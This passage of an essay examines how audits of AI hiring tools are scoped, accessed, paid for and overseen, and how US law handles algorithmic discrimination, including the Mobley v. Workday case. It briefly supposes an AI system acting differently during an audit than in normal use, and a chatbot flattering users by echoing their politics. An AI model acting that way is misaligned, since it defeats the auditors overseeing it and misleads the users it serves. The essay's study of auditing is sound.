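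Better calculations don't help people who are missing from the data, such as the older workers in Barcelona or the blind applicant who gave up on the form. Gerchick and colleagues make ten recommendations for future laws, including a central register of audits and checks for bias by age and disability, but doubt that even all ten would be enough. They also want auditors to examine the whole hiring process, including the people who use the tool.

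### Is a narrow audit still worth having?

Defenders of narrow audits can argue that these audits are worth doing even though they don't cover everything. Wilson and colleagues ruled out some serious faults at Pymetrics, such as a fairness test that didn't work or a model that used race directly. They also listed what they had left out, so a careful client would have known to ask about real applicants. Even Galdon Clavell and González Sendino, who criticise almost every part of New York's method, welcome the law as an important step.

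This defence is sound as long as nobody treats the result as proof of fairness, but vendors and auditors often encourage people to do so. One vendor wrote that its audit had ensured its screening features "are not influenced by any biases", although the public version didn't give the number of applicants in each group. Another company's audit used only test data, and its online dashboard marked every result in green. Gerchick and colleagues also describe an auditor who declared that tools had "passed" even when most applicants' race or sex was unknown. They found no published audit in which this auditor had failed a tool.

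They suggest that lawmakers set rules for how auditors word their conclusions. A useful statement would give the jobs and dates the audit covered, the stage of hiring, the number of applicants left out, and the groups the audit didn't check. A 58-year-old applicant in New York could then see that the auditor hadn't checked how the tool treats people her age.

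## Who can audit, with what access and independence?

To report how a hiring tool treats 58-year-olds, an auditor has to see enough of the tool and be free to publish what she finds. Few auditors have both that access and that freedom. Workday's employees can examine every part of Candidate Skills Match, but they answer to Workday, which has kept its bias tests from the applicants suing it. A journalist is independent of Workday but can't see the ratings its software gives. A hired auditor usually sees more than the journalist but is less independent because her client pays her.

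### What each kind of access can show

An auditor with black-box access can submit inputs to a system and see only its outputs. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* compares this to crash-testing a car. With white-box access, the auditor can also inspect the model's weights (its internal numbers) and retrain it to see what changes. Casper, Kolt and colleagues (2024), in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, add a third kind, "outside-the-box" access, which covers the training data, code, internal test results and other records.

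| Access | A question it can answer | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Black-box (queries only) | Does the score change if the applicant is older? | Why it changes, and what untried inputs would do |
| White-box (model internals) | Does the model register the applicant's age at all? | What the developers knew and intended |
| Outside-the-box (data, records and staff) | Who chose what the model predicts, and did anyone object? | How the finished model behaves |

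Cen and Alur argue that every auditor should at least be able to query the finished model. Developers can train very different models on the same data, so the data and code can't show exactly how the product behaves. Queries also require few resources and reveal few trade secrets, and the auditor can repeat them after every update. However, a system may behave differently during an audit than in ordinary use.

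Casper and colleagues argue that black-box access, which lets an auditor only query a model, is insufficient for a rigorous audit. Suppose an auditor suspects that a chatbot flatters its users by agreeing with their politics. She can find examples by querying it, but she can't rule the problem out because she can't try every conversation. With access to the model's internals, she could check whether it represents a user's politics at all. If it doesn't, it can hardly tailor its answers to them. If it does, she still has to find out whether it uses that information. The tools for reading a model's internals are also imperfect. When the paper appeared in early 2024, outside auditors of the leading models generally had only black-box access, though some developers have since given reviewers more.

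Facebook's news feed is an example of what auditors can miss if they can only query a system. Around 2017, one of the formulas that ranked posts gave an emoji reaction five times the weight of a "like". The company's data scientists found that posts that drew the angry emoji were disproportionately likely to contain misinformation, toxicity or low-quality news. An outsider with test accounts might have noticed a lot of angry posts, but would have struggled to tell whether Facebook was promoting them or people were writing more of them. An auditor with the formula could have seen the weight and asked Facebook to justify it. Facebook did not detect the problem until 2019 and did not disclose it. The public learned of it from a whistleblower in 2021.

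The two papers disagree less than their conclusions suggest. Cen and Alur accept that queries can't reveal a developer's intentions, which matter in much of American law, and Casper and colleagues accept that queries are useful. The access an auditor needs depends on the question. She needs only Candidate Skills Match's ratings and the applicants' ages to compare how it rates older and younger applicants, but she would need Workday's records to find out whether the company knew of a gap and ignored it.

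### Who has to prove what

Companies also have a statistical reason to share little. Cen and Alur treat an audit as a hypothesis test. They write g(f) for a measure of how far a system f breaks a requirement, so the system complies if g(f) is zero or less. An auditor who presumes that the company has complied starts from the hypothesis

H₀: g(f) ≤ 0

and rejects it only if the evidence against it is strong.

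Suppose an audit requires that a hiring tool select men and women at the same rate. If the employer shares 100 records, in which the tool selected 25 of 50 men and 18 of 50 women, the gap could be due to chance, so the auditor can't reject the hypothesis that the rates are equal. With 1,000 records and the same selection rates, the tool would fail. An employer that suspects its tool is biased therefore has a better chance of passing if it shares fewer records.

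If the auditor instead presumes that the tool is biased, the employer must supply enough records to convince her otherwise. This gives large employers a good reason to share their records. But it is harsh on small ones, because a company with 100 applicants may be unable to prove that its tool is fair even when it is.

### When the company picks the auditor

An auditor who gives a client a failing result may not be hired again. The client can also look for a more lenient auditor, which accountants call opinion shopping. *Outsider Oversight* (Raji, Xu and colleagues, 2022) collects evidence of this from other industries. Car owners who can choose an emissions testing station favour lenient ones, for example, and inspectors of suppliers' factories are more lenient at factories they have inspected before.

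The client may also control what the auditor examines and who reads the result. HireVue, which sells software for assessing job candidates, hired the auditing firm ORCAA. According to Raji and colleagues, the auditors reviewed the documentation for just one of its assessments and didn't independently evaluate its data or models. HireVue then made people sign a non-disclosure agreement before they could read the report. Pymetrics published its audit in full but marketed it as a "third-party audit". Other researchers objected to that label in an open letter, because the company had funded the audit and several of its employees were co-authors.

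Audit-washing means using a weak audit to make a system look accountable. The German Marshall Fund's *AI Audit-Washing and Accountability* gives an example from privacy. The US Federal Trade Commission often requires companies that settle privacy cases to get an outside assessment. Google submitted one that suggested perfect compliance, although during the same period it had lost several court rulings, including some that suggested it had broken federal wiretapping law. A company can also audit-wash without hiring an auditor. Clearview AI, which built its facial recognition database from photographs it took from the internet, advertised perfect accuracy under a method it attributed to the ACLU, one of its critics. The accuracy claim did not address people's objections to Clearview taking the photographs.

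Auditors sometimes criticize the companies that hire them. In 2018 Facebook commissioned a civil rights audit led by Laura Murphy, a former ACLU official. In their final report in 2020, her team called some of the company's decisions about Donald Trump's posts "significant setbacks for civil rights". Facebook promised to adopt more of the auditors' proposals, but not all of them. It probably helped that Murphy had a reputation to protect and that the report was public, since auditors have less reason to risk criticizing a client in a report only the client will read.

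### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

The best evidence on how to pay auditors comes from pollution audits of factories in the Indian state of Gujarat. Since 1996, Gujarat has required heavily polluting plants to hire an auditor, who measures their pollution three times a year and reports to the state regulator. The safeguards were strict on paper. Auditors had to renew their certification every two years, could audit the same plant for at most three years in a row, and could lose their certificates for inaccurate reports.

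*Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) found that plants paid about 24,000 rupees for an audit, although properly auditing a textile plant, the most common kind of plant, would have cost about 40,000. Some auditors apparently weren't taking all the measurements.

The researchers worked with the regulator on a two-year experiment at 473 plants. They left about half under the old system and randomly chose the rest for a new one, with four changes:

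- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random.
- A central fund paid the auditor a flat fee of 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work and a small profit.
- Independent engineers repeated a random 20% of the auditors' readings without warning, usually within a couple of weeks.
- In the second year, auditors earned between 35,000 and 52,500 rupees, depending on how well their readings matched the engineers'.

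Under the old system, 29% of audits falsely reported pollution as below the legal limit. Many of the false readings were just below the limit, presumably because that looked more believable. Auditors under the new system were 80% less likely to report a false pass. Some auditing firms worked under both systems at once and were more truthful under the new one, so better auditors don't explain the result.

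The plants also polluted less, by an average of 0.21 standard deviations, which is modest compared with the usual variation between plants. The dirtiest plants cut back most. They had the most to lose if auditors reported honestly, because the regulator saves its harshest penalties, such as cutting off electricity, for plants far above the limit.

The researchers introduced the changes as a package, so they can't say how much each one contributed. They also raised the money for the central fund themselves, so it's unclear who would pay in a permanent system. The new system didn't lead more plants to file audits. In both groups, roughly 30% filed nothing in a typical year, much as many New York employers have published nothing.

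### No meter for fairness

In Gujarat, the auditor and the engineer could take the same kind of sample from the same chimney and compare it with a legal limit. Algorithm auditors have no agreed measure. One honest auditor might compare Workday's ratings while another compares interview rates, and they could report impact ratios of 0.95 and 0.7 for the same tool. A re-check couldn't show that either had cheated. If auditors' pay depended on matching the re-check, they would mainly learn to guess which measure the checker preferred.

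Random assignment and central payment, though, remove an auditor's reason to please the company, whatever she measures, and are probably the parts of the experiment that carry over best to algorithmic audits. Re-checks would also work where a law specifies the calculation. A second auditor could recalculate the impact ratios from the same hiring records and catch any invented figures, but she wouldn't catch a harm the law leaves out, such as bias by age.

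Inspectors can also learn to apply the same rules more consistently. Raji and colleagues cite research in which food safety inspectors disagreed 60% of the time about how to apply the health code to identical conditions. In a randomised trial, training and peer review made their inspections more accurate and consistent.

The regulator may be the hardest part of Gujarat's audit system to copy. Plants there cut their pollution because an honest report of high emissions could bring heavy penalties. Audits of hiring tools may change nothing, even when honest, if no one penalises a low impact ratio.

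### What auditors say about their work

In *Who Audits the Auditors?*, Costanza-Chock, Raji and Buolamwini (2022) identified 438 people at 189 organisations involved in algorithmic audits or closely related work. They received 152 survey responses, 56 of them from people who had taken part in an audit.

The answers support both sides of the dispute over insiders and outsiders. No internal auditor reported lacking the data or technical access they needed, while 58% of hired auditors and half of third-party auditors did, though each group had at most 16 people. But Meredith Whittaker, then at the AI Now Institute, said that company lawyers would block internal audits to preserve "plausible deniability", since a company that hasn't looked for discrimination can say it didn't know of any.

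Access also gave auditors little power. Four out of five had recommended changes that nobody made, and 65% lacked a commitment from the organisation they audited to fix problems by a set date. Auditors were secretive themselves, often because clients required it. Of 43 auditors asked to share their process, seven linked to any documentation and only four to results, although 82% of respondents favoured mandatory disclosure in some form. Just 7% used a standard framework and tools, another sign that the field has no agreed method of measurement.

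The survey predates enforcement of the New York law, and most respondents were American. It also focused on professional auditors, so it provides less evidence about community groups.

### Borrowing from accountants

Financial auditing is one model for making algorithmic audits more consistent. Lam, Davidovic and colleagues (2024) adapt it to software in *A Framework for Assurance Audits of Algorithmic Systems*. They all work for BABL AI, which sells these audits.

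In their version, the company usually does the testing, and the auditor checks its work against published criteria. She first learns what the system does and how the company uses it. The company then submits documents to show that it meets each criterion. The auditor checks that this evidence is genuine, for instance by watching an employee repeat a calculation. Finally, she publishes her opinion, including whether the company met each criterion and passed overall.

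For New York's law, Lam and colleagues require more than impact ratios. The company must also assess the risks of bias itself and put someone in charge of them who has enough influence to change the product. Their example is a hiring tool that displays candidates over several pages, so that recruiters mostly contact the people on the first page. An auditor who tested only the scores would miss this, but one who read about it in the risk assessment could ask for a ratio that accounts for page order.

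That depends on the company noticing the problem and writing it down. Lam and colleagues concede that testing the system herself better protects an auditor against rubber-stamping. They prefer to check the company's tests, partly because it is quicker and partly because an auditor who runs the tests may be a poor judge of her own work.

Their framework also lets the company pay the auditor, provided there are strict rules against conflicts of interest. They admit that strict auditors lose business, since little stops others from winning clients by making their audits easy to pass. Gujarat's old system is a warning because it already had certified auditors, limits on how long they could serve a client, and penalties for false reports.

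Financial auditing has had the same problem. Arthur Andersen earned both audit and consulting fees from the energy company Enron, whose accounts overstated its profits by $1.5 billion. In 2002 Congress created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board to inspect and discipline auditors. Congress also restricted the other services auditors could sell to the companies they audit, but those companies still choose and pay their auditors.

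### Auditors nobody invited

Journalists and academics can avoid the conflict by auditing without permission, but then they risk being sued. Facebook sent a cease-and-desist letter to New York University researchers studying how it delivers adverts. Instagram, which Facebook owned, threatened legal action against AlgorithmWatch, a German research group. Clearview AI subpoenaed civil society groups that had investigated it.

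American auditors have worried most about the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, an anti-hacking law, because collecting data automatically often breaks a website's terms of service. In *Sandvig v. Barr* (2020), a federal court held that researchers would not commit a crime under the act by breaking these terms to study discrimination. The Supreme Court read the act more narrowly in another case the next year. A company can still sue for breach of contract or close the researcher's account.

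A safe harbour would protect auditors who follow certain rules. Raji and colleagues suggest that professional standards could set the conditions for legal immunity. An auditor might lose her credentials if she sold a company's information to a competitor, used its data for anything other than the audit or failed to keep it secure. In 2024 Shayne Longpre and other AI researchers instead asked developers to promise not to sue or ban people who test their models in good faith. Companies could make this promise without new legislation, but they could also withdraw it if an audit embarrassed them.

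Companies have reason to want conditions on a safe harbour for research. An academic used a personality quiz to collect data on up to 87 million Facebook users, and the data ended up with the political consultancy Cambridge Analytica. A safe harbour that covered anyone who claimed to be doing research would also protect people like him.

### Who checks the auditors in 2026?

Raji and colleagues want an oversight board for algorithmic audits, modelled on the one for accountants. It could vet auditors before they received access, discipline them, and forbid them to sell other services to the companies they audit. A regulator or accreditation body would choose the auditor, or a central fund would pay the auditor, much as in Gujarat. Raji and colleagues prefer accreditation by a professional body to a government licence because studies of accountants and teachers give mixed evidence that licensing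 improves quality, and licences tend to reduce the supply of workers. However, the auditors and researchers surveyed in *Who Audits the Auditors?* ranked accreditation among the lowest of 13 priorities for regulation.

The main international standard for auditors, ISO/IEC 42006 (ISO, 2025), is much narrower than this. It sets requirements for organisations that certify companies' AI management systems under ISO/IEC 42001. Accreditation bodies can use it to judge whether a certifier is competent. The British edition, *BS ISO/IEC 42006:2025* (BSI, 2025), includes specific criteria for certifiers' staff because the market is so new.

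This should make it harder for unqualified firms to sell certificates, but the certificates cover only how a company manages AI. New York City requires the auditors who measure hiring tools' outcomes to be independent of the employer and vendor, but not to hold any certificate.

Accreditation could also shut out the people who have found some of the worst problems. *Law and the Emerging Political Economy of Algorithmic Audits* (2024) describes a field driven largely by traditional auditors, standards bodies, share prices and venture capital. *Addressing the regulatory gap* (2024) argues that audits by researchers and civil society are vital, alongside audits by contractors such as the "big four" accounting firms. Raji and colleagues would also let journalists, law firms and public interest groups qualify for accreditation. If only large firms could afford accreditation, a safe harbour tied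 to it would protect the auditors who least need protection.

### Protecting companies' secrets

Companies' main objections to deeper access are that auditors could leak trade secrets or personal data, create security risks and cost too much. While lobbying the European Union in 2021, Google argued that there would always be better ways to check an AI system's performance than reading its source code. That is often true, but checking performance doesn't help an auditor find out why Facebook weighted emoji so heavily.

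Several designs give auditors more access without handing over the model. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology tests facial recognition through a software interface, which protects companies' models. For deeper tests, a company could give auditors a mock model and mock data for developing their tests, then run the finished tests on the real ones. Auditors could also work in a secure room at the company, as nuclear inspectors do. The International Atomic Energy Agency employs more than 300 inspectors from about 80 countries to visit nuclear facilities.

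Some information is still risky to share, because an auditor could use it to reconstruct the model. Casper and colleagues therefore want companies to be able to object to particular requests, with a third party settling disputes. But they note that employees may be a greater risk than auditors, since AI companies regularly recruit each other's researchers.

To protect personal data, an auditor could calculate selection rates on the employer's own computers and take away only the totals, leaving out groups so small that a total would identify someone.

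Cost is a stronger objection for small companies. Raji and colleagues cite an estimate that public companies spend an average of $2.2 million complying with the financial reporting rules adopted after Enron. Querying a system costs far less than sending a team on site, so a regulator could start with queries and demand more access only when the results look bad or complaints accumulate.

Auditors could also keep some of their findings private. The accounting board does not publish some of the faults it finds in an audit firm's work if the firm fixes them within 12 months. A similar rule for hiring software would give vendors a reason to cooperate and fix faults quickly, but the applicants whom the faulty version rejected might never learn about the fault.

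## Can the law recognise harms that fit no existing category?

An applicant who learns that faulty software rejected her can sue only if the law counts what happened to her as an injury. Many lawyers and regulators think existing law already covers most such cases, because an employer who discriminates breaks the same statute whether a clerk or a computer sorts the applications. Four American federal agencies took this view in a joint statement in April 2023. The best evidence for it is that people have successfully challenged algorithms under ordinary discrimination and consumer law.

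*Bridging Research Gaps Between Academic Research and Legal Investigations of Algorithmic Discrimination* (Chien, Zink and Chen, 2025) analysed 15 American enforcement actions, at least six of which had settled by May 2025. In one, Massachusetts renters sued SafeRent, whose software scored prospective tenants partly on their credit histories. Some of the renters had housing vouchers, which guarantee the landlord a monthly payment, and they complained that the software didn't properly account for this. SafeRent, a vendor like Workday, owned none of the flats, but it paid $2.28 million and agreed to change how it scored people with vouchers.

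Consumer law let the Federal Trade Commission act against Rite Aid, a pharmacy chain that used facial recognition to look for shoplifters, without a wrongly accused customer having to sue. The software produced more than 900 alerts in five days for one photograph of a suspect, and false matches were especially likely for women and for Black, Latino and Asian customers. Rite Aid settled and accepted a five-year ban on using the technology.

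Settlements are weaker evidence than rulings, because companies often settle without admitting anything. A list of cases also can't show how many people had no way to bring one, and critics think there are many.

### Harms that nobody can sue over

American federal courts hear a lawsuit only if the plaintiff has standing, which requires a concrete injury that the defendant caused and the court can remedy. In 2011 a car dealer in California refused to sell to Sergio Ramirez because a credit report from TransUnion flagged him as a possible match for someone on a government list of terrorists and drug traffickers. TransUnion had compared only first and last names. Ramirez sued on behalf of 8,185 people with the same kind of alert in their files, and a jury awarded them more than $60 million.

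In *TransUnion v. Ramirez* (2021), the Supreme Court ruled by five votes to four that only the 1,853 of them whose reports TransUnion had sent to businesses had standing to claim damages for the inaccurate files. The other 6,332 had the same misleading alert in their files but no proof that anyone outside the company had seen it. The majority compared them to someone whose enemy writes a defamatory letter and leaves it in a desk drawer.

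A federal court asks whether an injury closely resembles one that American courts have traditionally recognised, such as lost money or a damaged reputation. A rejected job applicant should usually meet this test because she has lost a chance of work. If software wrongly rates an applicant "low" but no recruiter opens the rating, she might not meet it, even if the rating could lose her the next job. Congress can't remove this requirement just by making the faulty rating illegal. But state courts set their own rules on who has standing to sue, and some are more generous.

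In *Privacy Harms* (2022), the legal scholars Danielle Citron and Daniel Solove argue that judges recognise too few kinds of injury. They describe seven types of privacy harm: physical, economic, reputational, psychological, discrimination, relationship and autonomy harms. Autonomy harms include manipulation and loss of control over personal data. Judges readily accept a broken leg or a stolen payment as harm, but often dismiss anxiety or a higher risk of future fraud as speculative.

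Citron and Solove also question whether plaintiffs should always have to prove harm. Someone has to work out what victims lost if a law is meant to compensate them. But when a law is meant to deter companies, Citron and Solove argue, requiring proof of harm lets a company keep breaking the law as long as the damage is hard to see. The majority in *TransUnion* thought that the government, which answers to voters, should enforce the law on behalf of the general public, rather than private plaintiffs.

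Even a concrete loss may be too small to sue over. Suppose a faulty application form wastes half an hour of 200,000 people's time. At $20 an hour, they lose $2 million together, but each person loses only $10, too little to justify hiring a lawyer. Class actions, in which a few people sue on behalf of everyone, are meant for this situation, but the judge has to agree that the claims have enough in common. Companies can also use contract terms that force each person into separate arbitration, and the Supreme Court has generally upheld such terms since 2011.

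Sometimes a group has clearly lost out, but nobody can tell which members did. Suppose a hiring tool selects 50 of 100 men and 40 of 100 women, and an unbiased version would have selected ten more women. Each of the 60 rejected women has a one in six chance of being among those ten. If a court requires each woman to show that she would probably have been selected without the bias, all 60 lose. Courts in discrimination cases have sometimes divided the lost pay among all the qualified applicants instead. But in *Wal-Mart v. Dukes* (2011), the Supreme Court refused to let about 1.5 million women calculate their back pay by extrapolating from a sample. The law offers even less to a group demeaned by image search results, since the results don't deny any member a job or a loan.

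Other victims never find out that software judged them. According to Clearinghouse's *Mobley v. Workday, Inc*, Derek Mobley had to infer it from rejection emails that arrived outside business hours and within an hour of his applications. He had applied for more than 100 jobs. Someone who applied for three might not have noticed a pattern, and the deadline for a federal job discrimination complaint is usually 180 or 300 days. Even people who want to join Mobley's case can't tell whether they qualify. Under a plan the court set out in August 2025, they fill in a form, and an administrator checks whether the employers they applied to had used Workday's AI features.

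### How a disparate impact claim works

Disparate impact law addresses some of these problems because plaintiffs don't have to prove intent to discriminate. The Supreme Court accepted the idea in *Griggs v. Duke Power* (1971), and Congress wrote it into employment law in 1991. A claim about race or sex has three steps.

The plaintiffs start with a statistical disparity. Suppose a tool recommends 450 of 1,000 white applicants and 300 of 1,000 Black applicants, an impact ratio of 0.67. The plaintiffs must show that the gap is too large to be due to chance and that a particular practice caused it. If they can't separate the parts of the hiring process, the 1991 statute lets them challenge the whole process as one practice. That could help where a tool and the recruiters who use it together cause harm.

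The employer can then justify the practice by showing that it is job-related and consistent with business necessity, for example with evidence that people with high scores later do better work.

The plaintiffs can still win by identifying a less discriminatory alternative. Perhaps the tool marks people down for gaps in employment, and without that rule it would recommend 420 Black applicants and predict performance just as well. The employer loses if it refused to adopt this version.

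Age claims are harder to win. An employer can defend itself by showing that it relied on a reasonable factor other than age, even if a less discriminatory option was available. The more than 15,000 people who have joined Mobley's age claim therefore have weaker legal protection.

### Who falls outside it

Federal employment law protects groups defined by characteristics such as race, sex, religion, disability and being 40 or over, but software can sort people in many other ways. In *The Theory of Artificial Immutability* (2022), the legal scholar Sandra Wachter discusses algorithmic groups such as dog owners and sad teenagers. If a tool learned to give lower scores to people who use an old web browser, they could sue only by showing that the rule mostly disadvantaged a protected group, such as older people. They would have no claim if it affected a random mix of people, even if the rule were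 arbitrary.

A private American employer can generally reject an applicant for any legal reason, even a bad one, or for no reason. This may be tolerable when the applicant can try elsewhere. Kathleen Creel and Deborah Hellman argue in *The Algorithmic Leviathan* (2022) that arbitrary decisions become a serious moral concern when the same algorithm, or several trained on the same data, shuts a person out of many opportunities. The repeated rejections in the Pymetrics data are the kind of pattern they worry about. Disparate impact law compares groups, so it doesn't address the harm to a single person whom every employer's software rejects.

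Whether people can sue over disparate impact also depends on the setting. Title VI of the Civil Rights Act covers organisations that receive federal money, including most hospitals, but the Supreme Court ruled in *Alexander v. Sandoval* (2001) that private individuals can't use it to bring such claims. Black patients who missed out on extra care because software predicted costs instead of illness would therefore have struggled to bring a claim like Mobley's.

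### What the Workday case has settled

Workday didn't employ Mobley or the other applicants, so the applicants needed another legal basis for suing it. They first argued that it was an employment agency. The court rejected this in July 2024 because, as Akin Gump's *Court Allows Discrimination Claims Against AI Hiring Tool to Proceed* (2026) explains, nothing showed that Workday recruited candidates. But the court accepted that Workday might be its customers' agent, since those employers had plausibly handed it their traditional job of rejecting and advancing applicants.

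This theory depends on how much the software decides. A vendor has a better defence if its tool only ranks applicants and a recruiter makes the final choice, even if the recruiter always follows the ranking. Workday appeals to this distinction when it insists that it "made none of the decisions".

Several rulings have since favoured the applicants. In May 2025 Judge Rita Lin provisionally allowed the age claim to proceed as a collective action, which each person must opt in to join. According to Bloomberg Government's *Workday AI Bias Suit to Go Forward as Age Claim Class Action*, she reasoned that whether the system disadvantages people over 40 is a question common to all of them, regardless of how much weight each employer gave the system's recommendations.

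Workday then argued that age discrimination law doesn't let job applicants bring disparate impact claims. Two federal appeals courts have said the same, but HR Dive reports that Lin disagreed in 2026. In July, according to Law360's *Mobley v. Workday, Inc*, she refused to let Workday appeal on this point before the case ends. A higher court could still reverse her, which would end the largest part of the lawsuit.

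The ruling with the widest reach may be the one from 22 June 2026 (Maatman, Brown and Underwood, *California Federal Court Grants In Part And Denies In Part Workday’s Motion*). Lin held that the plaintiffs could use California's discrimination law because Workday allegedly designs and runs its tools from its headquarters there. Under that law, an agent is directly liable for its own conduct, so the plaintiffs don't have to prove that each employer also broke the law. That would remove much of the problem of many hands for vendors based in California, even when the applicants live elsewhere.

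| Claim or theory | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|
| Disparate impact by race, age and disability under federal law | Continues |
| Discrimination under California law | Continues |
| Race claim by an Asian American plaintiff | Lin dismissed it because the plaintiffs hadn't sought permission to add it |
| Intentional discrimination under federal law | Lin dismissed it in July 2024 |
| Workday as an employment agency | Lin rejected it in July 2024 |
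| Workday as a direct employer | Lin struck it out in June 2026 as unauthorised |

In the disability claim, one plaintiff alleges that the software can infer illness from proxies such as medical leave and screen people out on that basis. Lin allowed the allegation, but nobody has yet shown that Workday's tools do this.

The applicants have had more success with their legal arguments than with obtaining evidence. PPC Land's *Workday faces bigger discrimination lawsuit* reports that in July 2025 the court ordered Workday to list the customers that had switched on the AI features of HiredScore, a company it had bought. *California Federal Court Clarifies Limits On AI Bias Testing And Applicant Data*, by Maatman, Brown and Underwood, explains that in May 2026 a magistrate judge ordered Workday to produce the reports on its own workforce that it had filed with two federal agencies. Workday uses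 the same tools to hire its own staff, so the filings may show whether it knew of possible disparities. But the standard form counts employees by race, sex and job type, not by age.

The same judge refused to order disclosure of the bias tests or the customers' applicant data. PYMNTS reports that Workday had to produce historical data behind its bias audits, though Maatman and colleagues mention no such order. The applicants' own lawyers caused some of their difficulties. In January 2026 the court in *Mobley v. Workday, Inc* (2026) said the evidence strongly suggested that the lawyers had been "asleep at the wheel for the past seven months".

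### Why a finding of bias often fails as evidence

The ruling on Workday's bias tests gives companies a way to look for bias without creating evidence against themselves. Houston Harbaugh's *The Black Box Stays Partially Closed*, a newsletter for defence lawyers, calls the ruling a "roadmap". Companies can follow it by having lawyers control the tests from the start. The court decided that Workday didn't waive privilege by mentioning its bias testing in a public fact sheet. A vendor can therefore advertise that it tests for bias and keep the results from the people suing it, provided it doesn't rely on those results in court.

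Tests that a company prepares for a regulator are much harder to protect from disclosure. A compulsory audit such as New York City's is therefore more useful to rejected applicants than a better voluntary audit that goes through the legal department.

Plaintiffs who get an audit may still lack the evidence they need. Chien and colleagues found several gaps between academic research on fairness and what investigators needed in the 15 cases. Academic auditors often report a difference in error rates or selection rates, but a court generally also wants to know whether the difference is large enough to matter in practice and whether the challenged software caused it.

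The Apple Card investigation shows how a suspicious pattern can fail these tests. Customers complained that the card's credit decisions discriminated against women. New York's financial regulator used regression analysis, which compares people with similar finances, and found no unlawful discrimination. For each complaint, the bank could point to factors such as income, debts or missed payments. Those factors may reflect older inequalities between men and women, but a lender can often justify using them.

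Tracing the cause is harder when one score is used to calculate another. SafeRent's software used credit scores, which other companies calculate from records that reflect past discrimination. An auditor could find a racial gap in SafeRent's ratings without knowing how much of it SafeRent had added.

Auditors also rarely look for a less discriminatory alternative, although a case may depend on whether one exists. Several models can be equally accurate overall and still treat groups differently, so a less discriminatory one often exists. Finding it usually requires training many models on the company's data, which the plaintiffs may not have. Chien and colleagues want faster ways to search, but these won't help plaintiffs who lack the data.

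Missing information about race causes a different problem. Investigators often estimate race from a person's surname and address, using a method called Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding. In simplified form:

P(Black | surname, area) ∝ P(Black | surname) × P(area | Black)

Suppose half the people with a certain surname are Black and half are white, and Black Americans are four times as likely as white Americans to live in a certain area. Someone with that surname who lives there has an 80% chance of being Black.

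Mistakes in these estimates tend to hide discrimination. Suppose a tool selects 50% of white applicants and 35% of Black applicants, a ratio of 0.7. If an investigator gets race wrong for 20% of the people she labels white and 20% of those she labels Black, she will measure rates of about 47% and 38%. The ratio rises to 0.81, so the tool appears to satisfy the four-fifths rule.

Better records can help plaintiffs, as mortgage lending shows. American lenders must report data on their loan decisions under the Home Mortgage Disclosure Act, so borrowers who sued Navy Federal Credit Union for racial discrimination in 2023 could cite research based on that public data. Mobley has no equivalent data for hiring. Chien and colleagues' 15 cases are an incomplete count drawn from public documents, so companies may have withheld more than the researchers could see.

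### Washington retreats and some states advance

In April 2025 President Trump signed Executive Order 14281, which made it federal policy to eliminate disparate impact liability "to the maximum degree possible" and told agencies to make enforcing it a low priority. The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which had supported Mobley in court a year earlier, then told its staff to close pending disparate impact complaints by the end of September. In December the Department of Justice removed disparate impact from its own rules under Title VI. Private citizens already couldn't sue under those rules, so the change left almost nobody to enforce them.

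The order can't repeal the 1991 statute, so private lawsuits over hiring continue. But the EEOC could investigate at public expense and demand records before anyone sued. An applicant without a lawyer has lost the agency most likely to investigate on her behalf. Supporters of the order argue that disparate impact law pushes employers to consider race to balance their figures, which they regard as discrimination.

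Some states have moved in the opposite direction. California's Civil Rights Council adopted regulations, in force since October 2025, that apply the state's job discrimination law to automated decision systems. Under the regulations, an employer's agent can include a company that screens applicants for it, which supports the theory against Workday. Employers must keep the relevant records for four years. Courts can consider whether an employer tested for bias, how good and recent the tests were, and what it did about the results. An employer that wants credit for its tests will probably have to disclose them and give up the privilege that protected Workday.

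Since January 2026, Illinois's House Bill 3773 has barred employers from using AI that discriminates against a protected class, even unintentionally, in decisions such as hiring and promotion. It also bars them from using postcodes as a proxy for such a class and requires them to give notice that they use AI for these decisions. This helps people who would otherwise never learn that software judged them, but they still can't tell from the notice whether it treated them fairly.

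Employers in Connecticut have been unable since October 2026 to use their reliance on automated technology as a defence to a discrimination claim, according to *AI Hiring Bias Case Targets 15,000 Workday Claims* (Mills, 2026). This probably confirms existing law more than it changes it, because American employers have long been answerable for the selection methods they choose, although Mills presents it as a major change.

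These states mostly give people better ways to prove familiar kinds of discrimination. None of the three protects users of old web browsers. Their rules may also face a federal challenge, because another executive order, in December 2025, set up a task force to contest state AI laws in court.

### Proposals for new claims

Legislators could define new injuries and attach a fixed payment to each, as Illinois did for biometric data in 2008. Under its Biometric Information Privacy Act, a company that collects someone's fingerprint or face scan without written consent owes $1,000 for a negligent violation and $5,000 for a reckless or intentional one. In 2019 the state's Supreme Court ruled that people could sue without showing any harm beyond the violation itself. Facebook later paid $650 million to settle a class action over its photo-tagging software, which is good evidence that a statute defining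 a new harm can make companies pay for something courts once ignored.

Illinois's biometric privacy law also shows the danger of setting damages badly. In 2023 the state's supreme court decided that every scan was a new violation. The restaurant chain White Castle, whose workers scanned their fingers to use its computers, estimated that it could owe more than $17 billion. Illinois changed the law the following year so that each person could recover only once for repeated scans. A legislature that created a right against arbitrary rejection would have a more difficult task, because it is harder to tell whether a hiring decision was arbitrary than whether a company took a fingerprint without consent.

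Collective lawsuits help with small losses, but only if the members have enough in common. Workday objects in its November 2026 filings, summarised by Bot Mutiny, that the applicants applied to hundreds of employers over six years and that the three tools differ. If Lin agrees, the 15,000 people in the age claim would have to sue separately, and most would probably give up. Legislators could make such cases easier by requiring vendors to record which applicants their software scored, so that the court could decide who belongs in the case without relying on forms and guesswork.

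Rights to an explanation don't depend on proving a loss. In 2023 the European Union's Court of Justice ruled that SCHUFA, a German credit agency, could itself be making an automated decision when it calculated a score that lenders relied on heavily. A European job applicant might therefore have rights against a vendor without showing that the vendor was the employer's agent. In 2025 the court ruled on the case of an Austrian woman who was refused a €10-a-month mobile phone contract after an automated credit check. It held that she was entitled to a clear account of how her data had been used, and that a complicated formula wouldn't be enough.

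An explanation is most useful for finding an error in one person's file, such as TransUnion's match between two names, and much less useful for finding a pattern. Apple's bank could give a plausible reason for each decision it was asked about, but the regulator still had to analyse many applications together to check for discrimination. A right of appeal has a similar limit, because a reviewer who sees one application can correct a mistake in it without noticing that the software marks down everybody over 50.

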